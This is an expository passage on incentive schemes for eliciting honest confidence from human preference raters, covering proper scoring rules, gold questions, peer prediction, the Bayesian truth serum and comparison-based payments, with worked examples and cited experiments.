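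For each format, the developer would divide the judgments into a more confident half and a less confident half, splitting equal answers at random. A useful format would show a large gap between the two halves in how often the fourth rater agreed. If agreement is around 75%, the number of judgments per format needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two formats' gaps is roughly

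$$n \approx 8 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}200.$$

With four raters per comparison, this requires about 4,800 judgments, or more if a few people supply most of them. If the soft label should instead mean the chance of being right, an expert would have to replace the fourth rater.

If two formats show similar gaps, the developer can use the faster one. Calibration shouldn't decide between them, since the developer can correct the numbers afterwards. The pilot should also check how often raters in each format pick the same winner as the fourth rater, because asking about confidence might change which winner they pick.

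## Which payments reward honest confidence when answers can be checked?

A rater who earns the same whatever confidence they report has no financial reason to think hard about what to report. If a comparison has a known answer, the developer can make a bonus depend on both the rater's choice and their stated confidence. A proper scoring rule is a formula for such a bonus under which raters maximize their expected pay by reporting exactly what they believe. Some formulas that look sensible lack this property.

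### Three ways to pay for confidence

Let $p$ be the probability that the rater privately gives to their choice being right, and let $f$ be the confidence they report. The quadratic rule starts from a bonus of one dollar and deducts the squared error from the Brier score. The rater loses $(1-f)^2$ dollars if the choice is right and $f^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

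The second term doesn't depend on the rater's report, and the first is zero only when $f = p$, so the rule is proper. A rater who is 70% sure expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.22 by reporting 80%, 0.25 by reporting 50% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

The logarithmic rule deducts $-\ln f$ if the choice is right and $-\ln(1-f)$ if it is wrong. The slope of the expected loss is

$$-\frac{p}{f} + \frac{1-p}{1-f} = \frac{f-p}{f(1-f)},$$

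which is negative below $p$ and positive above it, so the loss is again smallest at $f = p$. But a wrong answer at 100% confidence costs an infinite amount, so the developer has to cap the reports.

The most obvious formula pays $f$ dollars if the choice is right and $1-f$ dollars if it is wrong, where $f$ is the rater's reported confidence. If the rater's true confidence is $p$, the expected pay is $(1-p) + (2p-1)f$. This rises with $f$ whenever $p$ is above 50%, so a rater who is 51% sure maximizes expected pay by reporting 100%.

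The table shows the expected pay, in cents, for a rater who is 70% sure. For the logarithmic rule, reports stop at 99% and payments are scaled to range from zero to one dollar.

| Report | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 85.1 | 50 |
| 70% | 79 | 86.9 | 58 |
| 80% | 78 | 86.3 | 62 |
| Highest allowed | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, give the condition that every smooth proper rule must meet. If a rater reports slightly more than their true belief $p$, the extra loss if they are wrong must be $p/(1-p)$ times the extra gain if they are right. At a belief of 80%, the ratio is four to one. Under the linear formula it is always one to one, which meets the condition only at a belief of 50%.

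### How little a misreport costs

With a one-dollar bonus under the quadratic rule, misreporting confidence by ten points lowers a rater's expected bonus by one cent, whatever the rater believes. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss in this example is smaller, about 0.6 cents. Raters who report 50% every time collect 75 cents under the quadratic rule without reading anything, only 4 cents less than an honest rater who is 70% sure can expect. The developer can't subtract 75 cents from everyone's pay, because some raters would then owe money. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) notes that crowdsourcing platforms don't allow such penalties.

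Raters won't easily learn from experience that honest reports earn more. Suppose a rater who is 70% sure on every question considers reporting 80%. The honest report earns 5 cents less each time the choice is right and 15 cents more each time it is wrong. Its advantage averages 1 cent per question, with a standard deviation of about 9 cents. The rater would need about 230 checked answers to have a 95% chance of earning more in total by reporting honestly.

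### Risk aversion and payment in lottery chances

Raters may also care about how much their pay varies. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 70% pays 91 cents if the choice is right and 51 cents if it is wrong, while a report of 50% pays 75 cents either way. A cautious rater may accept slightly lower average pay to narrow that gap by reporting closer to 50%. For someone who values money by its square root, the best report is about 65% when they are 70% sure and 83% when they are 90% sure. A developer who took these reports at face value would underestimate the rater's confidence.

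Shah and Zhou doubt that risk aversion matters much in crowd work. People complete tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so their hourly earnings quickly approach the average.

Economists who worried about it more devised a payment that should work however people feel about risk. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, offer a fixed prize and let the report affect only the chance of winning it. In the quadratic version, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the number is larger than the rater's squared error. A report of 70% gives a squared error of 0.09 if the choice is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, so the chance of winning is 91% or 51%. For a rater who really is 70% sure, the overall chance is

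$$0.7 \times 0.91 + 0.3 \times 0.51 = 0.79.$$

Under the binarized scoring rule, a rater's report determines their chance of winning a fixed prize, and reporting their true confidence gives the highest chance. The only outcomes are winning and not winning, so anyone who prefers to win should report honestly. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the ordinary quadratic rule.

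The argument assumes people can combine their uncertainty about the answer with the odds of the lottery. The lottery also leaves the incentive just as weak, since misreporting confidence by ten points lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point.

### Explaining the payments made reports less truthful

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule by telling students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and then asking them for that chance. To answer correctly, students only had to repeat the number on the screen. The prize was eight dollars.

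All participants were told that they could maximize their chance of winning by reporting their most accurate guess. Groups of about 60 received different additional information about the payment.

| Information about the payment | False reports | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% | Of these reports, share moved toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| A verbal description of the procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
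| Exact chances of winning, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |

The percentages in the last two columns are out of all reports for which the true chance wasn't 50%. Showing people exactly how the payment worked roughly doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the increase came from reports that were too close to 50%.

The payoffs may explain this. A participant who knows that the chance of red is 80% can report 70% instead. This lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. It lowers the overall chance of winning only because red is four times as likely as blue, and losing 5 points to gain 15 can look attractive. The calculator removed part of the problem by combining the two chances into one. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50%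 because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose from the pairs of winning chances that the rule offers, without asking about their beliefs. The first chance in the pair had a 20% or 30% probability of counting. Most people didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. In the 20% case, 51% chose a pair that corresponds to a report closer to the middle, and 20% chose one closer to the nearest extreme. The payments themselves therefore seem to draw people toward the middle.

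Risk aversion doesn't explain this well. It shouldn't affect reports under the binarized rule, and participants' separately measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. An online test of the ordinary quadratic rule gave a similar pattern: 39% of reports away from 50% were false when people saw the payments, compared with 26% when they didn't.

The bias can also hide real differences between people. In another experiment, participants estimated their chance of having come first in a group of four at adding numbers. Men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well among participants who hadn't seen the payment details, but only 4 points higher among those who had, a difference that could have been due to chance. Preference raters who shade their reports toward 50% would similarly make clear and doubtful comparisons look more alike.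 If they started out overconfident, a developer might mistake the shading for greater honesty.

### Does the problem depend on the screen?

Healy and Kagel found much less misreporting on easy questions. They compared the binarized rule with a price list, in which each row offers a choice between two bets. One bet pays the prize if the person's answer is right. The other pays it with a stated chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who is 70% sure should prefer the first bet until the stated chance passes 70%, so the row where they switch reveals their belief. The computer then picks a row at random and plays out the bet the person chose there.

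A price list requires weaker assumptions than the binarized rule, because people only need to pick the better bet in each row. But its incentives are half as strong. Reporting 80% instead of 70% matters only if the computer picks one of the ten rows in between. In those rows, the misreport lowers the chance of winning by an average of 5 percentage points, so it lowers the overall chance by half a percentage point.

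When the correct report was 60%, 97% of individuals gave it under the binarized rule, 92% under the price list and 92% when they saw no payment details. Healy and Kagel also had people work in pairs, then checked the pairs' chat messages for signs that they were reporting something other than what they believed. These signs appeared in 8 of 61 pairs under the binarized rule, 3 of 61 under the price list and none of 31 without payment details. On harder questions, the chats showed signs of confusion and mistakes much more often than manipulation.

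Healy and Kagel then tried the improper linear rule, under which anyone who thinks an event more likely than not maximizes their expected payment by reporting 100%. On the question whose correct answer was 60%, nine in ten people still reported 60%. The researchers conclude that people aren't very sensitive to these incentives and may dislike lying. This is reassuring about honesty, but it also means a truthful report is weak evidence that the payment worked.

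Participants in the original study clicked on a slider while the chances of winning changed beside it, whereas Healy and Kagel's participants typed a number. Healy and Kagel suggest that imprecise clicks or distraction by the payment details may explain the earlier results. Distraction remains possible, but imprecise clicking can't be the whole explanation, because the groups that saw no payment details used the same slider and made half as many false reports.

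Other follow-ups add little so far. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) confirmed the bias toward the middle, but only by reanalyzing the original data. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment with a planned 140 participants but ended up with 8. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon) compared several theoretically sound payments with simply asking people online, and reports that the sound payments didn't always give better data.

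The two teams disagree, but their results support similar practical advice. The developer should tell raters truthfully that an accurate report gives them the best expected result, describe the procedure in the instructions, and keep the payment figures off the screen where raters answer. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the details, since the incentives themselves are supposed to make people honest. They suggest asking for less precise reports and increasing the difference in pay between the possible answers.

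### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou's scheme requires less precision from workers. They can skip any question, and the scheme is meant to make them answer only when their confidence is above a threshold $T$. Their bonus depends on a few gold questions, whose answers the developer already knows, hidden at random among the others. With $T$ at 50%, three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct gold answer. Skipping a gold question leaves the bonus unchanged, and a single wrong gold answer reduces it to zero.

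In general, a correct answer multiplies the bonus by $1/T$. Answering a question with confidence $p$ therefore multiplies the expected bonus by

$$p \times \frac{1}{T} + (1-p) \times 0 = \frac{p}{T},$$

which is above 1 only when $p$ is above $T$. Preference raters choose between two responses, so even a guess has a 50% chance and doubling would give them no reason to skip. A threshold of 75% would work better. The bonus would then start at about 34 cents and grow by a third with each correct answer, to 45, 60 and finally 80 cents.

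Shah and Zhou prove that a payment scheme can meet two modest requirements only if workers lose everything for one mistake. The first is that workers do best by answering exactly when their confidence is above $T$. The second, which Shah and Zhou call "no free lunch", is that a worker who gets every attempted gold question wrong receives the minimum payment, taken here as zero.

The proof uses the fact that a worker whose confidence is exactly $T$ must be indifferent between answering and skipping. For any fixed set of other answers,

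$$T \times \text{pay if right} + (1-T) \times \text{pay if wrong} = \text{pay if skipped}.$$

By the second requirement, a worker who gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest earns nothing. If the worker had answered one of the skipped questions, the payments for a right and a wrong answer would have to average zero, and since payments can't be negative, both must be zero. Repeating this step for each skipped question shows that one wrong answer always leaves the worker with nothing, however many others are right. The same equation gives the multiplier of $1/T$ for each correct answer.

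The scheme also pays careless workers very little. Someone who guesses on three two-choice gold questions earns an average of 10 cents out of a possible 80, compared with 40 cents if each correct answer paid a third of the maximum.

A second version lets raters say how sure they are. The developer chooses the levels and the confidence thresholds between them, and the formula gives the multipliers. For example, a developer might want raters to skip below 60%, say "fairly sure" from 60% to 80%, and say "very sure" above 80%. The developer also sets the confidence at which a rater would be indifferent between "very sure" and skipping if those were the only options, here 70%.

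| Answer | Multiplier if right | Multiplier if wrong | Expected, 55% sure | Expected, 70% sure | Expected, 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fairly sure | 1.29 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.21 |
| Very sure | 1.43 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.29 |

Raters maximize their expected bonus by choosing the option intended for their level of confidence. A rater who is 70% sure loses about 7% of the expected bonus by claiming to be very sure, which is a much larger penalty than the quadratic rule imposes for a small exaggeration. This version is also the only one that rewards honest confidence if raters must receive the minimum payment when they claim the highest confidence on every gold question they answer and get them all wrong.

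Shah and Zhou tested the schemes on nine Mechanical Turk tasks, including labeling images and transcribing speech. In each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 could skip questions under the double-or-nothing payment, and 35 reported their level of confidence. Workers in the last two groups made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and their more confident answers were more often right. When the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote, skipping reduced the error rate in most cases, often by half or more, at a similar or lower cost.

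These results can't show how much the payment contributed, because the workers on fixed pay had no option to skip. The improvement might have come just from letting people say they didn't know. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and don't expect workers to understand the payment fully after a few tasks. They expect its guarantees to matter more once people have had time to look for ways to exploit it.

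### What gold questions can check in preference work

Double or nothing assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer. Some preference comparisons come close to this, such as when one response contains code that fails a test, a wrong date or instructions that a written safety policy forbids. For matters of taste, a payment based on gold answers rewards raters for predicting the judgment of whoever at the company chose those answers.

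Errors in the answer key hurt raters most when one mismatch wipes out the bonus. If 5% of the gold answers are wrong and there are ten gold questions, a rater who judges every comparison correctly and claims to be sure will still lose the whole bonus about 40% of the time. The quadratic rule penalizes a mismatch less, and under it the rater does best by reporting 95% instead of 100%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give a simple model of careless rating that shows what kind of comparison makes a useful check. A rater judges a fraction $\eta$ of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If a careful rater would pick the gold answer with probability $s$, this rater matches it with probability

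$$\eta s + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(s - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

When all careful raters agree, a rater who is always careful matches the gold answer every time, and one who is careful half the time matches it 75% of the time. When careful raters split 75 to 25, the rates are 75% and 62.5%. When they split evenly, both rates are 50%, so no number of such questions can distinguish the two raters.

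### Gold questions and bonuses for preference raters

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that gold questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. They propose using a reward model to find such questions, choosing the comparisons on which its predicted probability is furthest from 50%. On the 10% of comparisons where the model was most certain, it agreed with the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried. Human experts could then check the selection.

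They tested the idea with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Each person judged which of two responses was safer for each of nine prompts. Two of the prompts were gold questions, and participants who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. For half of the participants, the gold questions looked like any others, while the other half saw the same two prompts with an added sentence telling them which response to select.

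| Gold questions | Accuracy on other questions, passed | Accuracy on other questions, failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary in appearance | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Gold questions that looked ordinary separated good from poor raters by only about 4 points more. With 45 people in each group and seven other questions per person, the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points, so it could easily be chance. The added instructions may also have confused careful participants. One instruction was to choose a response that explained how to hurt a former partner through social media, although the task was to pick the safer response.

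The experiment shows that gold questions can identify better raters. Everyone could earn the bonus, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. Raters also didn't report their confidence.

The two papers' mathematical results concern effort too. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure the shortfall between what a company gains under different payments and what it would gain if it could observe raters' care directly. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under a single bonus for passing a test, where $n$ is the number of checked answers. It shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ under pay that rises linearly with measured quality, and no other payment can make it shrink faster. If these rates hold at such small numbers, going from 25 to 100 checked answers would cut the shortfall to about 42% of its original size under the single bonus and to 25% under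 linear pay.

The single bonus does worse because raters adjust their effort in response to it. If their effort were fixed, more checks would quickly make the test almost perfectly reliable. But Liu, Cai and colleagues explain that raters who know they will pass comfortably can reduce their effort until they are close to the pass mark, where luck still affects whether they pass.

The linear rule fails for confidence, but that doesn't rule out paying in proportion to measured quality. Unlike stated confidence, which raters can raise just by choosing a higher number, measured quality rises only when they judge better.

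Liu, Wang and colleagues also analyze checking whether raters are consistent with themselves, which a company can do without an answer key. They find that this can require fewer checked answers than comparing raters with an expert, because raters may legitimately disagree with the expert. However, a lazy rater who always picks the longer response would also be consistent.

### Why clear gold questions may not teach raters about close ones

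The advice to use gold questions with nearly certain answers suits a developer who wants to catch careless raters, but it creates a problem for one who wants honest confidence. A bonus influences a report only if the rater thinks the comparison might be a gold question. Suppose 5% of comparisons are gold and raters can't tell which. A ten-point misreport that costs one cent on a gold question then costs an average of 0.05 cents per comparison. If raters notice that gold questions are always obvious, they can answer those honestly and report any confidence they like on close comparisons without losing any bonus money.

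Raters might also recognize gold questions because they have seen them before or because other raters have shared them. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend several tens of gold questions, perhaps up to a hundred, because raters can exploit a small set more easily. A larger set doesn't help if all the questions in it are conspicuously easy.

Gold questions could also mislead honest raters. Someone who gets 96% of them right might reasonably decide to report about 95% in general. If they match the reference on only 60% of close comparisons, reporting 95% there gives a Brier score of 0.36, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. Their scores on the gold questions would never show this. The risk is realistic because people tend to adjust their confidence too little when questions get harder, and calibration training on one task has carried over only partly to others.

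Liu, Cai and colleagues' experiment included no close comparisons, so it can't show whether good performance carries over to them. A reward model gave the recorded winner a probability above 99.99% on each gold question and above 90% on all the others. Their example of a pair without a clear answer is two long, very similar accounts of the history of the bed.

A developer could instead write gold questions whose answers are certain but hard to find. For example, two programs might differ only in how they handle an empty input, or two summaries might be identical except for one altered figure. Raters would get some of these wrong, so the developer could check whether answers given with 60% confidence were right less often than those given with 90%. Including questions at every level of difficulty would also make gold questions harder to recognize and give raters a reason to report low confidence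 when they are unsure. This works for code and facts, but not for matters of taste, such as which of two histories of the bed is more pleasant to read.

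## How can confidence be rewarded when no answer can be checked?

Developers can't write a gold question for which of two responses is more pleasant to read, but they can ask other raters to read both and vote. They can then base a rater's pay on how the confidence that rater reported compares with another rater's vote. This also works for close comparisons, which gold questions tend to leave out. The risk is that raters paid for matching one another will stop judging the responses.

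### Scoring against a second rater

The simplest scheme applies a proper scoring rule with a second rater's vote in place of the known answer. The first rater picks a response and reports a probability. The developer then draws another rater at random and counts the choice as right if that rater picked the same response. Under the quadratic rule, the developer deducts the squared error of the reported probability from a one-dollar bonus.

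The first rater doesn't know what share of raters would agree, so the best report is the share they expect on average. Someone who thinks the share is equally likely to be 50% or 90% should report 70%.

This payment therefore rewards raters for predicting other people's choices, not for being certain of their own. For example, a rater might firmly prefer the shorter of two responses but expect only 30% of others to agree.

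| Choice and report | Expected bonus |
|---|---|
| Short, 30% | 79 cents |
| Short, 50% | 75 cents |
| Short, 90% | 43 cents |
| Long, 70% | 79 cents |

The rater can vote honestly without losing money only if the scale goes below 50%. On a scale from 50% to 100%, the rater earns 4 cents more by voting for the response they like less than by casting any honest vote. Half-range scales did well in some experiments on general knowledge and face recognition, but a developer who pays for agreement should let raters predict any share from 0% to 100%.

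The best evidence for paying people this way comes from forecasting. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes, including one that Ezra Karger and colleagues tested in 2021 on 1,284 people from Prolific. Some participants earned money for predicting events, some for predicting what a team of superforecasters would say about the same events, and some had no incentive to be accurate. Those who predicted the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than the group without an incentive. They were slightly less accurate than the group scored on real outcomes, but the difference wasn't significant. They also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as that group.

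Lehmann notes that participants may have seen the superforecasters' answers as a close substitute for the truth. Ordinary raters might not see one another's answers that way. The nearest equivalent in preference work would be to score raters against a small panel of experts.

### When every rater follows the same cue

If all raters pick the longer response every time and report 100% confidence, every vote matches and everyone collects the full dollar without reading anything. Honest raters who agree on 75% of comparisons and report 75% each time would average 81 cents.

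Once the other raters vote for the longer response, a rater who votes for a better but shorter one loses money. No rater gains by changing strategy alone, so voting by length is a game-theoretic equilibrium. Honest voting is also an equilibrium if all raters hold calibrated beliefs about one another, but it pays less and takes more work.

Workers can find such equilibria without discussing them. Alice Gao and colleagues tested this in 2014 on Mechanical Turk with a repeated game in which each worker received a private signal and was asked to report it. As Lehmann describes, workers who earned more for certain combinations of reports quickly settled on false reports that paid better than the truth. Workers on fixed pay were more truthful. However, in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out that the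 task took almost no effort and that nobody had told the workers that honesty could be an equilibrium. Workers on fixed pay would probably be less truthful if honesty required reading two long responses.

Gold questions on which the longer response is clearly worse would reduce what raters earn by favoring length. In the example above, suppose that honest raters answer these questions correctly with full confidence, and that raters who favor length lower their reported confidence to account for such questions. Honest raters then earn more only if these questions make up more than about 19% of the work. If they make up 5%, each must pay about 4.4 times the usual bonus. The developer would also need similar questions for other cues, such as neat formatting or a confident tone.

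### Peer prediction

Peer prediction requires less from raters, who only have to report which response they prefer. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005 because paying for agreement gives raters who expect to be in the minority a reason to misreport their preferences.

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one, and the raters know which response is which. Everyone believes that the new model's response is better on 90% of prompts, and that each rater independently recognizes the better response 80% of the time. Before reading anything, a rater expects another rater to choose the new model with probability

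$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%.$$

A rater who prefers the new model's response after reading both should raise their estimate of the share of other raters who will choose it to 78%, while one who prefers the old model's response should lower that estimate to 62%. A rater who prefers the old response therefore still expects most others to choose the new one, and would earn more under a simple payment for agreement by voting against their own judgment.

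Under peer prediction, the developer turns each vote into a forecast and scores it against a second rater's vote. A vote for the new model becomes a forecast of 78%, and a vote for the old one becomes 62%. With the quadratic rule and a one-dollar bonus, the payments are as follows.

| First rater's vote | Second rater votes new | Second rater votes old |
|---|---|---|
| New | 95 cents | 39 cents |
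| Old | 85 cents | 62 cents |

A rater who prefers the old model's response expects to earn 76 cents by voting honestly and 73.5 cents by voting falsely. For a rater who prefers the new model's response, the expected payments are 83 and 80 cents, respectively. Honest voting pays more in both cases, provided the second rater is also honest.

The developer has to know the raters' shared beliefs to calculate these payments. Raters who prefer the same response must also draw the same conclusion about everyone else, but real raters differ in how common they think their tastes are. Cheating can also still pay more than honesty, because raters who always vote for the new model earn 95 cents each, while honest raters average 81 cents.

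Kong and colleagues prove that, for questions with two possible answers, a carefully chosen scoring rule and a small change to the scheme can generally make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other. Their proof still assumes the developer knows the shared beliefs. Their model also lets each report depend only on the rater's judgment and chance, so it excludes reports based on cues such as length, which raters can see without judging anything.

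### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum does not require the developer to know what raters believe. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposes asking each person to give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

If a share $x_j$ of raters choose response $j$, and $y_j$ is the geometric mean of their predictions for that share, then each rater who chose it receives

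$$\ln\frac{x_j}{y_j}.$$

The example continues with a large group of raters who all judge the same comparison. Those who prefer the new model's response predict that 22% of raters will choose the old model's, and those who prefer the old model's predict 38%.

| Better response | Share choosing old | Average prediction for old | Score for choosing old | Score for choosing new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
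| New | 20% | 24% | −0.19 | +0.07 |
| Old | 80% | 34% | +0.85 | −1.17 |

A rater who prefers the old response should still think it only 31% likely to be the better one, because the new model usually wins. An honest vote has an expected score of

$$0.31 \times 0.85 + 0.69 \times (-0.19) \approx 0.13,$$

while a vote for the new model has an expected score of about −0.31. Honesty pays even though this rater expects to be in the minority. It also pays for a rater who prefers the new response, with an expected score of 0.04 compared with −0.17 for lying.

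A second part of the score rewards the prediction. If a rater predicts shares $P_j$, this part is

$$\alpha\sum_j x_j\ln\frac{P_j}{x_j},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much predictions count. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and raters do best by reporting the shares they expect. The truth serum therefore collects a graded report as well as a choice, and the graded report is the same quantity that scoring against a second rater elicits.

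*Collective Revelation* illustrates the underlying assumption with wine. Each person's preference for red or white is like a random draw from a distribution that is common knowledge. People's predictions differ only because they use their own taste as evidence about other people's.

The scheme assumes that raters share the same prior beliefs, and it can punish honesty if they don't. For example, a rater might prefer short responses and correctly believe that only 20% of raters agree, while the others all predict 30%. Voting for the short response would score $\ln(0.2/0.3) = -0.41$, and voting for the long one would score $\ln(0.8/0.7) = +0.13$. The rater does better by lying because they know more than the others about how rare their taste is. Lehmann notes that a developer could easily check this assumption, but no study of the truth serum reports doing so.

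The original version also needs many raters per comparison. With only four, a single vote changes the observed share by 25 percentage points. Later versions work with as few as two or three raters, though some allow only yes-or-no answers.

Raters can also still coordinate. If everyone votes for the longer response and predicts that all others will, both parts of the score are zero. When $\alpha = 1$, the scores of all raters always add up to zero, so a group of honest raters also averages zero. It earns no more than a group that votes by length, even though honest raters have to read the responses.

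### Tests with online workers

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked 3,854 Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times and report the results, and paid them a bonus of one cent for each head they reported. About half of the workers also read that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the top third of scorers would receive 50 cents. Honest workers would be expected to report 50% tails. Workers reported 43% tails without this message and 47% with it, so the message reduced the excess of heads by more than half.

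In a second experiment, workers rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. The truth serum again brought reports closer to what honest workers would produce. Reports were closest to honest among workers who could see each option's current score before answering, but the difference between them and workers who had only read about the algorithm wasn't significant. Frank and colleagues found that raising the comparison group's pay didn't make it more honest. They acknowledge that workers who didn't see scores might have been more honest because they felt threatened by an algorithm that measures honesty.

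Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and argues that most tests of the truth serum are really tests of it. Researchers tell people that honesty will maximize their reward but don't explain the formula, so calculating the scores makes no difference. The message often works. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44% when the donation was real. With the message, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In another study, the message didn't change answers about health, well-being and language knowledge, although it slightly reduced people's tendency to accept a preselected answer.

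*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) provides more direct evidence. Participants said which items they recognized from lists in which a third were invented. In one experiment, as Lehmann recounts, the researchers never told participants that honesty would be rewarded and only showed them their scores after each question. Participants claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on, apparently because they learned from the scores. However, preference raters could use the same feedback to learn what most other raters choose.

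Judging content is closer to preference work than reporting coin flips is. *Designing incentives for inexpert human raters* (2011) compares 14 conditions for workers who analyzed content online. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the researchers, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen, named the truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers as the two front-runners. Both made workers think about how their peers would answer. The penalty did well even though it rewards conformity in theory, which suggests that attention mattered more than the exact formula.

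In one experiment, Aurélien Baillon and colleagues did explain the payments in full. They asked people to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the correct one. Before guessing, participants could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from the correct box. According to Lehmann, people who bet on other participants' answers did more of this work than people without an incentive, but less than people who bet on the real answer. Peer payments can therefore make people gather more information, at least when there is no easy cue to follow instead.

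Telling raters that honesty earns the highest reward requires more care here than with gold questions, because it is true only when the other raters are honest and the scheme's assumptions hold. Lehmann warns that people may stop trusting such instructions once they learn about these conditions.

### Bonuses and penalties from related comparisons

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a payment scheme designed for comparisons. Raters only pick a response and don't have to predict anything, and the developer doesn't need to know their beliefs.

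The payment requires a third response, C, to the same prompt. Suppose one rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater chose A, the payment depends on whether the second rater preferred C to B and whether the third preferred C to A.

| Second rater | Third rater | Order implied | Payment for choosing A | Payment for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
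| C over B | A over C | A, C, B | +2 | −2 |
| B over C | C over A | B, C, A | −2 | +2 |
| C over B | C over A | C first | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | C last | 0 | 0 |

A rater who prefers A has learned that A is probably strong and B is probably weak. C is therefore more likely to beat B than to beat A, so the first row is more likely than the second and the expected payment for choosing A is positive. The developer can add 2 to every payment so that nobody loses money.

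This reasoning relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C must be larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, the model gives a majority of 73% for each of those pairs and 88% for A over C.

Real comparisons can violate strong transitivity. Suppose 98% of raters prefer a clean response to the same response with a typo, 55% prefer the version with the typo to some unrelated response C, and 56% prefer the clean version to C. Strong transitivity would require the last figure to be above 98%. A rater still earns more by voting honestly in this case, but the expected payment for an honest vote for the clean response over the one with the typo is only $2 \times (0.45 - 0.44) = 0.02$, so raters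 have almost no incentive to be honest on the clearest of the three comparisons.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a rater earns more on average by being honest than by using any other strategy when the others are honest. Honesty also pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses every vote, which pays the same. Voting at random or always choosing the first response earns zero on average. The proof assumes that no response is expected to be better before anyone reads it, which rules out the earlier example with labelled new and old models. It also assumes that raters don't fall into groups with opposing tastes. Chen and colleagues warn that a rater whose payment depends on two people from an opposing group may have a reason to lie.

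The proof also doesn't cover raters who choose by length, because each vote in the model depends only on the rater's own preference and chance. If all raters chose the longer response, their votes would always fit a single ranking by length, and the average payment would be 0.67. If honest raters each followed a shared ranking of quality on 80% of comparisons, they would average $0.6^2 \times 0.67 = 0.24$, so choosing by length would pay almost three times as much as honesty.

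Chen and colleagues tested the payment on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They treated the rankings as honest and calculated what each person would have earned. The average was 0.137, and 76% of people had a positive total, compared with about half when random votes replaced the real ones. All sets of three kinds of sushi were transitive, but only 69% were strongly transitive, so the payment worked despite some violations. The 249 people were women of similar age from the same parts of Japan, but the results were similar for all 5,000 people in the dataset.

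A related payment scheme for social networks gives people a bonus for agreeing with a friend and a penalty for agreeing with a stranger. In data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, 76% would have earned a positive payment for truthfully reporting whether they listened to Lady Gaga. These were yes-or-no answers, not comparisons. The tests show that honest answers would have earned more than random ones, but they don't show how people would respond to the incentive, because nobody in either dataset was paid.

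### Agreement between rankings

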